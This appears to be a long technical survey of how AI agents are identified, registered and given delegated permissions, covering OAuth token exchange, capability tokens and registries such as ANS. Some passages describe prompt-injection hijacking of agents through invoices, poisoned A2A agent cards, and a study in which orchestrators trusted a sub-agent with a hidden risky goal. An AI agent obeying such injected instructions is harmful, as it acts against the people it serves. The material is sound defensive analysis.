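The steps so far assume that the company runs its own provisioning service and that the recipient accepts its credentials. Many agents instead run on a hosting platform and use services that belong to other companies. Someone might create an agent for every project or chat channel but usually lacks the authority to set up accounts at those outside services. Companies therefore end up giving all their agents one credential, according to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026).

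Carleton's proposal moves the job of vouching for agents to the platform. Suppose Translator's company runs its agents, including 3,000 short-lived workers, on such a platform, and the agents need glossaries from an online document service.

1. An administrator at Translator's company makes one entry at the document service's authorization server, the part of the service that issues access tokens. The entry names the platform's issuer for that company and sets out which agents get which permissions, such as letting the group `translators` read the glossary folder.
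2. The platform starts a new worker without telling the document service.
3. The platform signs a statement that contains the worker's permanent identifier, the intended recipient, an expiry time and properties such as its group.
4. The worker presents the statement. The authorization server checks the signature against the issuer's published keys and returns a short-lived access token.

The server must accept a worker it has never encountered, as long as the issuer is on its list. Nobody has to register 3,000 workers, and each still appears in the logs under its own identifier. The platform must use a different issuer for each customer. If customers shared one, every outside service would have to read the rest of the statement correctly to keep one customer's agents away from another's files.

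The scheme gives up some of the protection that Reader had. The signed statement is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires, after five minutes in Carleton's example. Carleton lists a proof of key possession as unfinished work and leaves checks on the running software out of scope. The outside service relies entirely on the platform to identify its own agents correctly. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the proposal as an exploratory personal draft, and most of its sections are placeholders.

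Programs that call AI companies' services already use a related method. Lombardo reports in *Assembly Required* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake accept short-lived workload credentials instead of static API keys.

### Keys that cannot leave the machine

A thief can still copy a short-lived key from ordinary memory before it expires, then sign messages as Reader from another computer. Campbell and colleagues recommend hardware protection for keys but do not require it, and say that a recipient must not assume from the credential alone that a key is protected this way.

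Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would keep an agent's keys in secure hardware, which signs on request but never releases the keys. A separate program would control the hardware and decide which requests to sign. The design resembles a passkey, a replacement for passwords that stores a key on a person's phone or laptop, but an agent could use it without a person touching the device each time.

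Recipients would see how well the hardware protects a key through one of four assurance levels:

- Level 0: the key is in ordinary software.
- Level 1: the key is in the operating system's key store, with no separate hardware. This level also includes agents with only a cloud workload identity.
- Level 2: the key is in dedicated hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop, but nothing isolates the agent's software.
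- Level 3: the key is in a protected area of the processor that also isolates the agent's code and measures the software before it runs.

The finance director's bank could then require level 2 for payments. Copying Reader's folder to a second server would no longer copy its identity, because the key would stay in the first server's chip.

Each key works for only one service, and the software that opens the connection, not the language model, supplies the service's address for the signature. If a hidden instruction sends Payments to a fake bank site, Payments has no key for that site. Any signature the fake site collects is useless at the real bank because it contains the fake site's address. These measures don't prevent a payment to the wrong account at the real bank, so the design can require a person to approve the specific action.

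Santhanalakshmi Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so the case for it rests on an informal analysis of threats and past incidents. Ganesan identifies a weakness on ordinary computers, where the hardware can keep a key from being copied but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The Authenticator would check this in software, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. Malicious code might then get Reader's signature without obtaining the key.

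### Decentralised identifiers

All of these methods require the recipient to know the issuer in advance. Campbell and colleagues leave out a way to find an unfamiliar issuer's keys, so the director's company and Translator's company would have to exchange keys by another secure route. This is manageable with one supplier but harder with hundreds.

An alternative is the decentralised identifier, which Huang and colleagues proposed for requests between companies. An identifier such as `did:web:translation.example:translator` leads to a public document that lists Translator's keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder, for example that an auditor has inspected Translator's handling of confidential files. Translator could show this credential to any customer, who would check the auditor's signature without contacting the auditor. Huang and colleagues would also use credentials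 to describe an agent's capabilities and origin, which a SPIFFE name does not cover.

The case for this approach is strongest in settings that the workload model handles poorly. In a review of AIMS, Sheffer writes that the model fits companies that build and run their own agents, but fits much less well when they rent agents from other firms, because they may be unable to inspect those agents or issue credentials to them. According to the minutes of the IETF WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting, one participant opposed adopting AIMS at that stage, saying it mixed up definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. There is also continuing interest in other approaches at the web standards body W3C, where a credentials group watched a demonstration in April 2026 of a separate framework for agent identity and delegation.

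Lombardo, a co-author of AIMS, argues that agents differ from other workloads mainly in their level of risk. They choose their actions as they run and often cross company boundaries. But they still need names, credentials and permissions, and companies already have working tools for all three. In Lombardo's view, the standards exist but lacked a description of how to assemble them. A new identity system would also require new software at every service an agent uses.

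A technical objection is that decentralised identifiers do not by themselves stop a Sybil attack, because each one proves control of a key and anyone can create thousands of identifiers. A verifiable credential helps only if the recipient has a reason to believe its issuer. Campbell and colleagues warn that a recipient who gets the issuer's keys by following a link in the credential would accept credentials from anyone able to run an issuer. The director's company would therefore still need a list of trusted auditors, much as it would need a list of issuers under WIMSE.

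The workload approach suits Payments, Audit and Reader better because one company controls their machines and can check what runs on them. The choice is less clear for Translator. Neither approach lets the director's company inspect Translator's servers, but a credential from an independent auditor would add evidence that Translator's own company cannot supply. An agent can also use both approaches, with workload credentials to prove that it holds a key and verifiable credentials to carry claims about it. The approaches may also become more similar, since two WIMSE contributors proposed a standard way to look up a trust domain's keys at the July meeting.

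### Passing as Reader

Salowey and Sheffer state that their protocol assumes that the issuer issues credentials honestly and that each program can reliably identify itself to the issuer. Both mutual TLS and signed messages depend on these assumptions, so the evidence check at start-up limits what any later check can establish.

Suppose the company's policy gives Reader's name to any process that runs under the account `reader` on `finance-2`. An attacker inserts malicious code into another program running under the same account. When the code requests a credential, the issuer gives it a genuine one with a new key, so the attacker doesn't have to forge or steal anything. If the code then sends Payments an altered invoice, the name, signature, recipient and nonce are all correct.

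A stricter policy also checks the fingerprint of the program file. This check blocks the attacker's separate program, but a fingerprint taken at start-up does not cover what happens to Reader afterwards. Sheffer suggested that high-risk messages carry fresh evidence about the sender's software. A proposal at the July meeting would put such evidence in the message itself so that it can pass through proxies. One participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session, and another that combining evidence about the platform with evidence about its keys is very complex.

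Even fresh evidence of this kind covers only the software. If a hidden instruction in an invoice hijacks Reader, Reader is still running the approved code on the approved server and will pass the next check. Payments cannot detect any of these substitutions from the credential, because it accepts whatever the issuer has accepted as Reader.

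## Registering, finding and counting agents

Payments cannot tell from a valid credential alone who is responsible for Reader, or whether the company meant to switch Reader off last month. Those facts belong in a registry, the authoritative record of which agents exist, who is responsible for them and whether they are active.

### An entry for Reader

The table shows what a full entry for Reader might contain and how much of it a registry can confirm.

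| Field | Reader's entry | What the registry can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/reader` | That no other entry uses it |
| Key | Reader's public key, or the issuer that certifies its keys | That the applicant can sign with the matching private key |
| Owner | The finance director | That the director confirmed the entry after logging in |
| Operator | The company's finance systems team | That the request came from the team's account |
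| Version | Code 3.2.0, with the name of the language model | The code's fingerprint, but not which model the outside provider runs |
| Capabilities | Reads invoices and returns their text | Very little, unless somebody tests Reader |
| Parent | None, because a person set Reader up | For a helper, that its parent signed the request |
| Status | Active | The registry sets this itself |
| Expiry | 31 March | The date |

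Reader's credentials last only hours and usually come with new keys, so the key field works better if it identifies the issuer. The owner is responsible for what Reader does, and the operator keeps it running. The capabilities field describes what Reader can do but doesn't give it permission to do it. Status and expiry are separate fields because someone has to change the status, while the expiry date takes effect even if everyone has forgotten the agent.

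Designers disagree about how much of this belongs in a registry. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry whose entries never expire and contain a permanent identifier, a status, and a history of the agent's keys and hardware. The proposal forbids fields for capabilities, roles or the operator's contact details, on the grounds that these change and that other services can publish them as signed statements about the identifier. Such a registry could confirm that Translator is the same agent as last year, but the director would need another source to find out who is legally responsible for it.

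### From enrolment to retirement

To enrol an agent, the operator applies and the owner confirms. The registry then has to check that the applicant holds the agent's key and has a right to the name. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties names to internet domains, which makes the right to a name simple to check. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a registration authority gives the applicant a value to place in the domain's DNS records (the internet's address book) or on its web server, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

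If the test succeeds, the agent gets two certificates. One covers the domain, and the other ties the agent's key to a name that includes the software version, such as `ans://v3.2.0.reader.buyer.example`. The authority then adds the registration to a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion.

Anyone may look up an agent in a public registry, while a company directory is usually open only to the company's own staff and software. The relying party should check that the answer came from the registry and is current. ANS offers three levels of assurance: the certificates alone, the certificates plus matching details in signed DNS records, and both plus proof that the registration is in the log.

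A lookup can also expose a false issuer. In Drake's design, competing companies called registrars enrol agents and issue their tokens, and each token names its issuer. The relying party must ask the registry which registrar currently serves that agent and reject a token from any other registrar.

Who can change an entry should depend on the change. The operator can reasonably record a new version of Reader but should not be able to name a new owner. For a change of key or registrar, Drake has the registry send a one-time challenge, which the agent signs with a key already in its entry. The registrar relays the messages but cannot make the change itself.

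ANS requires a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate whenever an agent's software or capabilities change, with a link back to the previous version. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its model. Requiring a new registration addresses this only if the supplier is honest. A monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but all three stay the same if the supplier swaps the model without registering the change.

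A retired agent's entry should stay in the registry, marked as retired, so that investigators can read old logs and nobody can reuse the name. The owner, the operator and the company's security team all need the power to retire an agent. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory for companies' own agents, each agent can have a sponsor, a person who answers for it, and the software can transfer the sponsorship automatically when that person changes jobs. Under ANS, the authority must revoke an agent's registration when it detects that the domain has changed owners.

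Drake allows only the holder of an agent's active key to retire that agent. If the director's company loses the only device that holds Reader's key, it cannot recover control of Reader's entry or mark Reader as retired. Services can still refuse Reader's requests.

### Who controls entry

A company directory is the most tightly controlled type of registry, because administrators decide which agents get in. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of the release notes. Microsoft has since moved the registry to Agent 365 and set 1 May 2026 as the closing date for Entra's registry pages. Entra still supplies the identities. Companies that registered agents through the old programming interface will have to register them again.

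Administrators of such a directory are also a risk. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports that the security company Silverfort found a flaw in Entra's role for managing agents. Someone with only that role could take over software accounts unrelated to agents by making themselves the owner and adding a new credential.

Agent-to-Agent (A2A), the protocol for messages between agents, lets an agent publish a description of itself, called an agent card, at a fixed address on its own website without anyone's approval. A client that has Translator's domain can fetch its card. To search for a translator without a domain, the client has to find a catalogue, and A2A does not define a standard one. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

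The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened a central registry in September 2025, but it lists servers that give agents tools and data, not the agents themselves. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), publishers log in through the code-hosting site GitHub and must also pass a DNS check to use a name based on a domain. The registry stores descriptions of servers while their code stays on other sites, so it depends on those sites' security. A company can also use such a registry to limit which servers its developers use, as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, allows (*Model Context Protocol Registry*).

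ANS sits between these, since anyone with a domain can register an agent. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intends to launch ANS as an open standard. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names* reports that GoDaddy, a domain seller whose staff helped write the draft, already runs an ANS registry and gives registered agents a badge. The Linux Foundation promises that users will be able to verify an agent's permissions. Under the draft, however, the registration authority only establishes who the agent is and leaves questions about its conduct to other services.

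Two further designs avoid a central gatekeeper. NANDA pairs an index of agents with AgentFacts, descriptions backed by signed statements that a client can check. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the public blockchain Ethereum, lets anyone who pays the transaction fee add an agent. The blockchain shows which account controls an entry, but not who owns that account.

| Design | Who controls entry | How a client verifies a lookup | State in late 2026 |
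|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | The company's administrators | By trusting the company's directory | Generally available, with the registry now in Agent 365 |
| A2A agent cards | Nobody, since each agent publishes its own | Website certificate and an optional signature on the card | Version 1.0, under the Agentic AI Foundation |
| MCP registry | Anyone with a GitHub account, plus a domain check for some names | By trusting the central registry | In preview, with a warning of possible data resets |
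| ANS | Anyone who controls a domain | Certificates, signed DNS records and log proofs | Draft standard, with a GoDaddy registry and a planned Linux Foundation launch |
| NANDA index | No single body | Signatures on statements about the agent | Research design, with some trials in companies |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | The blockchain's record | Proposed Ethereum standard |
| Drake's registry | Accredited registrars, with one registry for the world | A registry lookup, then proof that the agent holds its key | Individual draft with a beta version |

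### Look-alikes and false claims

Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. ANS alone does not stop the attacker, who controls the look-alike domain and can register an agent there. The draft lets agents add a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code that identifies an organisation, but doesn't require it. Payments would be safer if the payment agent started from the domain or identifier in the supplier's contract and refused any other.

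Drake separates permanent identifiers, which are random strings of 20 consonants, from optional readable names. If someone registers a name that belongs to another company and loses the dispute, the registry permanently retires the name and gives it to nobody. A squatter therefore has nothing to sell, but the false name still works until the dispute ends.

An agent can fake its capabilities more easily than its name. An A2A card lists an agent's skills in free text, and a model choosing a translator may rely on that text. Ghumare describes two attacks on cards. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send work. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the skill descriptions, and the client passes them to its own model with the rest of the card.

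A signature defends against the first attack. The publisher puts the card's fields into a standard order and signs the result. The client puts the card it received into the same order and checks the signature, so a changed address makes the check fail. But the card also contains the key's location, so the client still needs its own list of keys or organisations it trusts. A signature doesn't protect against a poisoned description that the publisher wrote.

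Signing is also voluntary. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists both the signature and the name of the organisation behind the agent as optional fields. Under the protocol, clients should verify signatures on cards that have them, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes. An attacker can therefore delete the signature from a copied card, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will still accept it. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, can check every card a client receives, including cards from a registry or a saved copy, if the developer turns the check on.

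None of these checks shows that Translator can translate a contract. The director's company could first test it on a few documents with known translations, or look for an independent audit. ANS lets agents link to audit reports from their published descriptions, but an annual audit may describe a version that the supplier replaced months ago.

### One chip for each identity

A registry of accurate entries can still mislead if one party owns many of them, as in a Sybil attack. Software keys are very easy to create, so Drake proposes that each identity use up a physical object.

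The strongest of Drake's five tiers relies on the TPM, a security chip found in many computers. Enrolment works roughly like this:

1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key built into the chip.
2. It encrypts a random value to that key, so that only this chip can recover it.
3. The chip creates a signing key for the agent and uses the random value to authenticate its reply. This proves that the new key came from inside the same chip.
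4. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the built-in key and sends it to the registry, which refuses the fingerprint if it has ever backed another identity.

A second tier does the same with the serial number of a physical security token. The whole world has to share a single registry, because if there were several, an attacker could enrol the same chip once in each.

Suppose each agent needs its own hardware token, and a suitable one costs €30. Ten thousand false agents would then cost €300,000, which would deter most spammers. But an attacker who wants to outvote one honest translation agent needs only two false ones, which would cost €60. Requiring scarce hardware therefore does little to stop small attacks, and it doesn't reveal that the two agents have the same owner.

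Honest users pay for the scheme too, and some cannot meet its conditions:

- Agents on rented cloud servers usually have a virtual chip, which the cloud company can create at will, so they get a lower tier.
- A server with one TPM supports one top-tier identity from that chip, however many agents run on it. Others need a token each.
- A chip or token stays reserved after its agent retires, so a buyer of second-hand equipment cannot use it for a new identity.
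- Hardware from a manufacturer outside the approved list does not qualify.

Agents without suitable hardware can enrol with a software key at the lowest tier. That keeps the registry open, but services worried about Sybil attacks would have reason to reject these agents.

The guarantee also depends on every registrar being honest. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist, and the registry would accept them because they are not duplicates. Auditors might catch this later. Drake's own organisation operates the beta version, which does not yet use the chip procedure above. That procedure has been tested on only four chips.

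### How a displayed name shifts authority

When an agent's model chooses which other agent to trust, the name in that agent's entry may influence it more than the agent's work does. Mao, Qian and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. In each task, an orchestrating agent could assign work to four sub-agents. One had a hidden risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction in a web page, and the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so any damage had to come through a sub-agent it had authorised.

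The orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent, except in some tasks that had no labels. Depending on the task, the label gave the model's name, its tier (top-end or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. Some labels were true and others were swapped. The 1,890 tasks covered 30 risky situations, and the researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. The results below come from the eight combinations that used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

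| Label | What the researchers measured | True label | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Orchestrator obtains the risky sub-agent's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | That response determines what gets carried out | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Risky sub-agent receives some of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | Orchestrator calls the risky sub-agent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | Risky sub-agent carries out the work | 14.6% | 18.5% |

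The labels had a large effect on which agents the orchestrator consulted and a smaller effect on what it finally did. Some of the difference may come from the models rather than the labels, because each task used one of four line-ups of models, and in the paper's worked examples the line-up changes with the label.

Across the 16 combinations, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72 per cent of the cases in which another sub-agent had contradicted it, with rates ranging from 48 to 100 per cent. When orchestrators could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2 per cent of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

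The researchers then tried three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, in three software environments. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine raised the score for harm at the end of the task from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, and barely changed it in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more persuasive. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three environments. The third defence, a forced check before any change to the files, improved most measures in OpenCode and Pi but worsened most of them in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often did not receive the safer answers. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

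If Reader is hijacked, it keeps its genuine name. A verified badge beside Reader's summary in the model's input may then make Payments' model less likely to flag the new bank account. The software around Payments should use the verified identifier to decide which requests from Reader to allow, but the model that judges the summary has little need for it.

### Agents that nobody registered

A registry lists only the agents someone has added to it. Microsoft describes finding the rest as the hardest part of managing agents. A security team can look for unregistered agents in three main places.

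The team first lists every API key, software account and OAuth permission in the company, along with its owner and when it was last used. A key for a language-model service that is active at three in the morning is probably being used by a program. This method misses the many agents that use a person's login.

Network records show which computers contact language-model providers or request other agents' cards. They do not show agents that run on an outside company's servers, or agents whose model runs on the same computer as they do. Encryption usually hides the content, so it can be hard to tell an agent from an employee using a chatbot. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. A company that sells access control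 for software commissioned the survey.

Cloud accounts show running programs, hosted agent services and bills for model use, but not agents that employees pay for with personal cards.

The team then compares its findings with the registry. Agents that are running but not registered need an owner or must be shut down. Registered agents that nobody has seen for months may be ready for retirement.

Two incomplete searches can also give a rough idea of how many agents both missed. Suppose a credential search finds 40 agents, a network search finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The network search found half of the agents that the credential search found. If it also found half of all agents, the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The searches found 50 different agents between them, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that the searches are independent, but both searches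 are likely to miss an agent that someone runs on a personal laptop with a borrowed login. If they do, the true number is higher than the estimate.

The best-known figure on this problem comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, which reported that 82 per cent of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, which sells products for securing agents, commissioned the survey. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

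If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points either way. The larger doubts are about who chose to answer and what they counted. The 82 per cent figure treats a company with one forgotten coding assistant the same as a company with 500 unmonitored agents. The news site Claw Times words the finding differently, as organisations that had discovered a previously unknown agent during the past year, which would include companies whose searches work well.

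The alliance reports that 65 per cent of organisations had an incident involving agents and that 61 per cent reported exposed data. The Paypers explains that the second figure is a share of the organisations with incidents, or about 40 per cent of the whole sample.

The survey is reasonable evidence that unregistered agents are common among the companies that answered, but it cannot show how many such agents a typical company has or how dangerous they are. Perhaps its more useful result, reported by Biometric Update, is that 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half of the sample must therefore have been both highly confident and aware of having had unknown agents.

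### Entries for agents that live for seconds

Translator's company may start 3,000 workers in a day, one for each invoice. If each had its own registry entry, the company would add 750,000 entries in a year of 250 working days, nearly all for agents that no longer exist. Drake's registry would have to keep them forever, and under the draft, registrars are supposed to limit how many identities they create. ANS registers versions instead, so all 3,000 workers would share one entry.

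An outside service needs to know that a worker belongs to Translator and that Translator is still active. It rarely needs to look up the particular worker in advance. One entry for Translator is therefore enough if the platform vouches for each worker, as in Carleton's proposal. The platform would keep its own list of workers, with each one's parent, start time and stop time, for anyone who later has to trace an altered amount.

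Some workers should still have a full entry. One that keeps running after its parent stops needs an owner, because nobody else will switch it off. The same applies to a worker that has lasting access to another company's files or can spend money without its parent's approval. The operator may not know in advance which workers these will be, so the platform could require an entry before first renewing a worker's credential. A worker that runs for only a few seconds would finish before that renewal.

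## Delegation from one agent to another

A registry can confirm that Reader exists and who is responsible for it, but not that Payments has asked it to open invoice 311 this morning. The delegation graph shows that permission as an arrow. For others to check the permission, Payments has to sign a statement that identifies Reader, lists what Reader may do and gives an end time.

Suppose the company keeps its invoices in an online file store, and Translator fetches the ones it works on. The store is then the relying party and has to decide whether a program from another company may open an invoice.

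### The token at each hop

Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, proposes a token format for this situation. In simplified form, the three tokens between the finance director and Translator could look like this:

| | Director to Payments | Payments to Reader | Reader to Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | `invoices.read`, `payments.create` | `invoices.read` | `invoices.read` |
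| Invoices | 300 to 399 | 305 to 315 | 311 |
| Largest payment | €50,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Expires | 31 March | 12 March, 17:00 | 12 March, 10:10 |
| Key the user of the token must hold | Payments' key | Reader's key | Translator's key |
| Position in the chain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Most tokens allowed in the chain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Link to the previous token | None | Hash of the first token | Hash of the second token |
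| Signed by | The company's issuer, after the director approves | Payments | Reader |

Reader's token repeats the payment limit, even though Reader cannot pay anyone, because under Asor's rules a missing limit means no limit. Every limit in one token must therefore also appear in the next. The hash ties each token to one predecessor, so nobody can present the token as the child of a broader one. Translator cannot delegate further because the chain already has the three tokens it is allowed.

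### Attenuation as a formula

Let S₀, S₁ and S₂ be the sets of actions that the three tokens permit. Attenuation requires that

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

where ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to". *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the general version for a chain of any length. If no agent can pass on an action that it does not have, no number of further delegations can add one.

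For example, if Translator asks for invoice 312, the store refuses the request because the invoice is not in S₂, even though all three signatures are valid and both Payments and Reader could open that invoice.

In the other case, a hijacked Reader writes Translator a token that includes `payments.create`. Reader's signature on it is genuine, but S₂ contains a permission that S₁ does not, so the store rejects the whole chain, including the permission to read invoice 311. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design, treats a request to widen authority as malformed.

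Before releasing invoice 311, the store checks the signatures, hashes, positions and dates, and compares each scope with the one before. It also checks that Translator holds the right private key and that no token is on the revocation list. Then it compares the request with the last token. The store can do all this without contacting anyone if it has the issuer's public key and a recent copy of the revocation list.

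Comparing two scopes requires a rule for deciding which is narrower. The rule is simple for payment limits, but software cannot tell whether "translate an invoice" is narrower than "read an invoice" unless somebody has defined how the two are ordered. *Overlaying Governance* concludes that any such ordering is specific to its domain. Asor avoids part of the problem by comparing only names and simple limits, and by refusing any action under a type of limit that the store does not recognise.

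The formula sets only an upper bound. A developer who copies Payments' entire scope into Reader's token still satisfies it, because the two sets may be equal. The formula also applies to each arrow separately, so a budget that several agents share still needs a running balance, such as Zhu and Wang's ledger. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out the same limitation.

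### Handing over the same token

The simplest way to delegate is to share a bearer token. Payments gives its token to Reader, and Reader gives it to Translator. The store can check that the token is genuine, but it has no delegation chain to verify, and all three agents look like Payments. The issuer doesn't learn that Reader and Translator have the token.

Anyone who steals the token from Translator can use every permission the director gave Payments, including making payments of up to €50,000, until the token expires. Kasselman and colleagues call it an "anti-pattern" for a tool to forward an agent's access token to other services. They describe an attacker who finds such a token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

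### Exchanging the token at an issuer

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another. Reader receives a token with the call from Payments. It sends this token to the company's authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that it can use at the invoice store. The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-director",
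  "act": { "sub": "reader",
           "act": { "sub": "payments" } },
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "aud": "invoice-store"
}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the agent uses, and `act` is the agent now acting, with earlier agents nested inside. If Translator later exchanged this token, its name would go in the outer `act` and Reader's would move one level in. The standard calls this delegation and also allows impersonation, in which the token identifies only the director, so the store cannot tell that an agent is involved.

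The `act` record helps distinguish Reader's two incoming arrows, because the nested name is `audit` when Reader works for Audit. But under the standard, the store must treat the names of earlier agents as information only and not use them to decide on access. So if Payments and Audit have different permissions, `scope` has to include the difference, and Reader's software has to use the right token for each job.

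The server may issue a token with a narrower scope, but the standard does not require it to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that recording a delegation chain does not by itself reduce the permissions passed along it, and that infrastructure should calculate the reduction at each hop. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 note on an IETF mailing list, points out that nobody signs the individual steps in the recorded chain, so a validly signed token can describe a delegation that never happened.

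Several drafts try to fix this. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable record of each hop. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice between "declared" and "verified" chains. In declared chains, the store relies on the authorization server to report the path accurately. In verified chains, each agent also signs its own step, which gives an auditor evidence that the agent took part.

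Any service that trusts the server can check its signature on an exchanged token. Someone who steals the token gets only that token's scope, often for a short time; the standard's example is a bearer token that lasts one minute. The server receives a request for each new delegation and can refuse it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) identifies a drawback: each delegation needs a round trip to the server, so no agent can delegate while the server is down.

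### Adding restrictions without an issuer

A capability token lets its holder make a copy with fewer permissions without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced a widely cited version in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message, and recovering the key from the code is impractical.

Suppose the invoice store has a secret key K. It creates a token from a random number and computes a first code. Payments and Reader then each add a restriction:

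- Store: k₀ = HMAC(K, random number)
- Payments: k₁ = HMAC(k₀, "operation = read")
- Reader: k₂ = HMAC(k₁, "invoice = 311")

Each code serves as the key for the next. Payments passes Reader the random number, its restriction and k₁, but keeps k₀ to itself. Translator ends up with the random number, both restrictions and k₂. Translator would need k₁ to remove "invoice = 311", and it cannot calculate k₁ from k₂. The store starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares its result with k₂. It then checks that the request meets both restrictions.

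Only a service that has K can do this check, so the director's company couldn't let another firm verify the chain without also letting it create unrestricted tokens. The codes also don't show which agent added which restriction. Macaroons are bearer credentials, so a thief gets whatever authority remains. An agent can reduce this risk by adding a restriction that requires fresh proof from another service, such as confirmation from the company's login system that it recognises the token's user.

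Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The creator signs the first block with a private key, and each later holder adds a block of restrictions with a new key pair that it then destroys. Anyone with the creator's public key can verify the token. According to Biscuit's documentation, a holder can add a block offline, but changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail. A holder can seal a token so that nobody can restrict it further.

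Niyikiza and Asor combine this approach with a defence against theft. Like Reader's identity token, each of their tokens works only for the holder of the matching private key. Niyikiza's tokens can restrict individual arguments, such as which file a tool may open. Both proposals are individual drafts.

Neil, a participant in the IETF discussion of Niyikiza's draft, objected that the earlier tokens in a chain remain valid after an agent narrows them, and asked what would stop the last agent from replaying one. Translator receives a copy of Payments' token because the store needs the whole chain. Asor replied that Translator cannot use that token without Payments' private key. But if an attacker has taken over Payments, the broader token still works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

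| | Same bearer token | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit | Chain tied to keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify the chain | Nobody, since there is none | Services that trust the issuer, mostly on its word | Services with the secret key | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the public key |
| What a thief gains | All of Payments' authority | The new token's scope, unless it is tied to a key | The remaining authority | The remaining authority | Nothing without the private key |
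| Does the issuer learn of the new arrow? | No | Yes | Not when an agent adds it | Not when an agent adds it | Not when an agent adds it |

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared existing standards and found that none did all three of these things: trace authority to a person, narrow it at every hop and fully protect it against theft. Their broker, a service that issues a new token at each hop, combines all three. In their tests, it confined a compromised sub-agent to its task. They work for a company that sells a related product.

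The choice between token exchange and capability tokens is partly a trade-off between speed and knowing which agents have delegated to which. Token exchange gives a company a current map of its agents with little extra work, whereas with capability tokens the company may not discover a delegation until an agent uses it. For a chain of only three hops inside one company, the map seems worth the delay of a round trip to the server.

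### Crossing into the second company

The last arrow leads into another trust domain, but Translator must still use its authority in the first company's store to open invoice 311. The store already has its own company's public key, and Reader has put Translator's public key in the token, so the store can verify the chain without trusting the second company's issuer. This is secure only if Reader obtained the right key. If Reader took the key from a look-alike agent card, the store will let the impostor in.

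Reader also needs permission to call Translator, which the second company's authorization server protects. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-step exchange:

1. Reader sends its current token to its own company's authorization server and receives a signed grant intended for the second company's server.
2. Reader presents the grant to that server. If the server trusts the first company's issuer and its policy allows the request, it issues an access token for Translator.

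The two companies have to agree on this trust in advance. They also need a shared vocabulary, because `invoices.read` may mean something different at the second company, or nothing at all. Asor notes that the standard behind this exchange does not enforce attenuation along a chain. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) instead proposes sending the whole chain with each request and having the other company check every link. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent who is acting across the token types involved, so that record may not carry over intact either.

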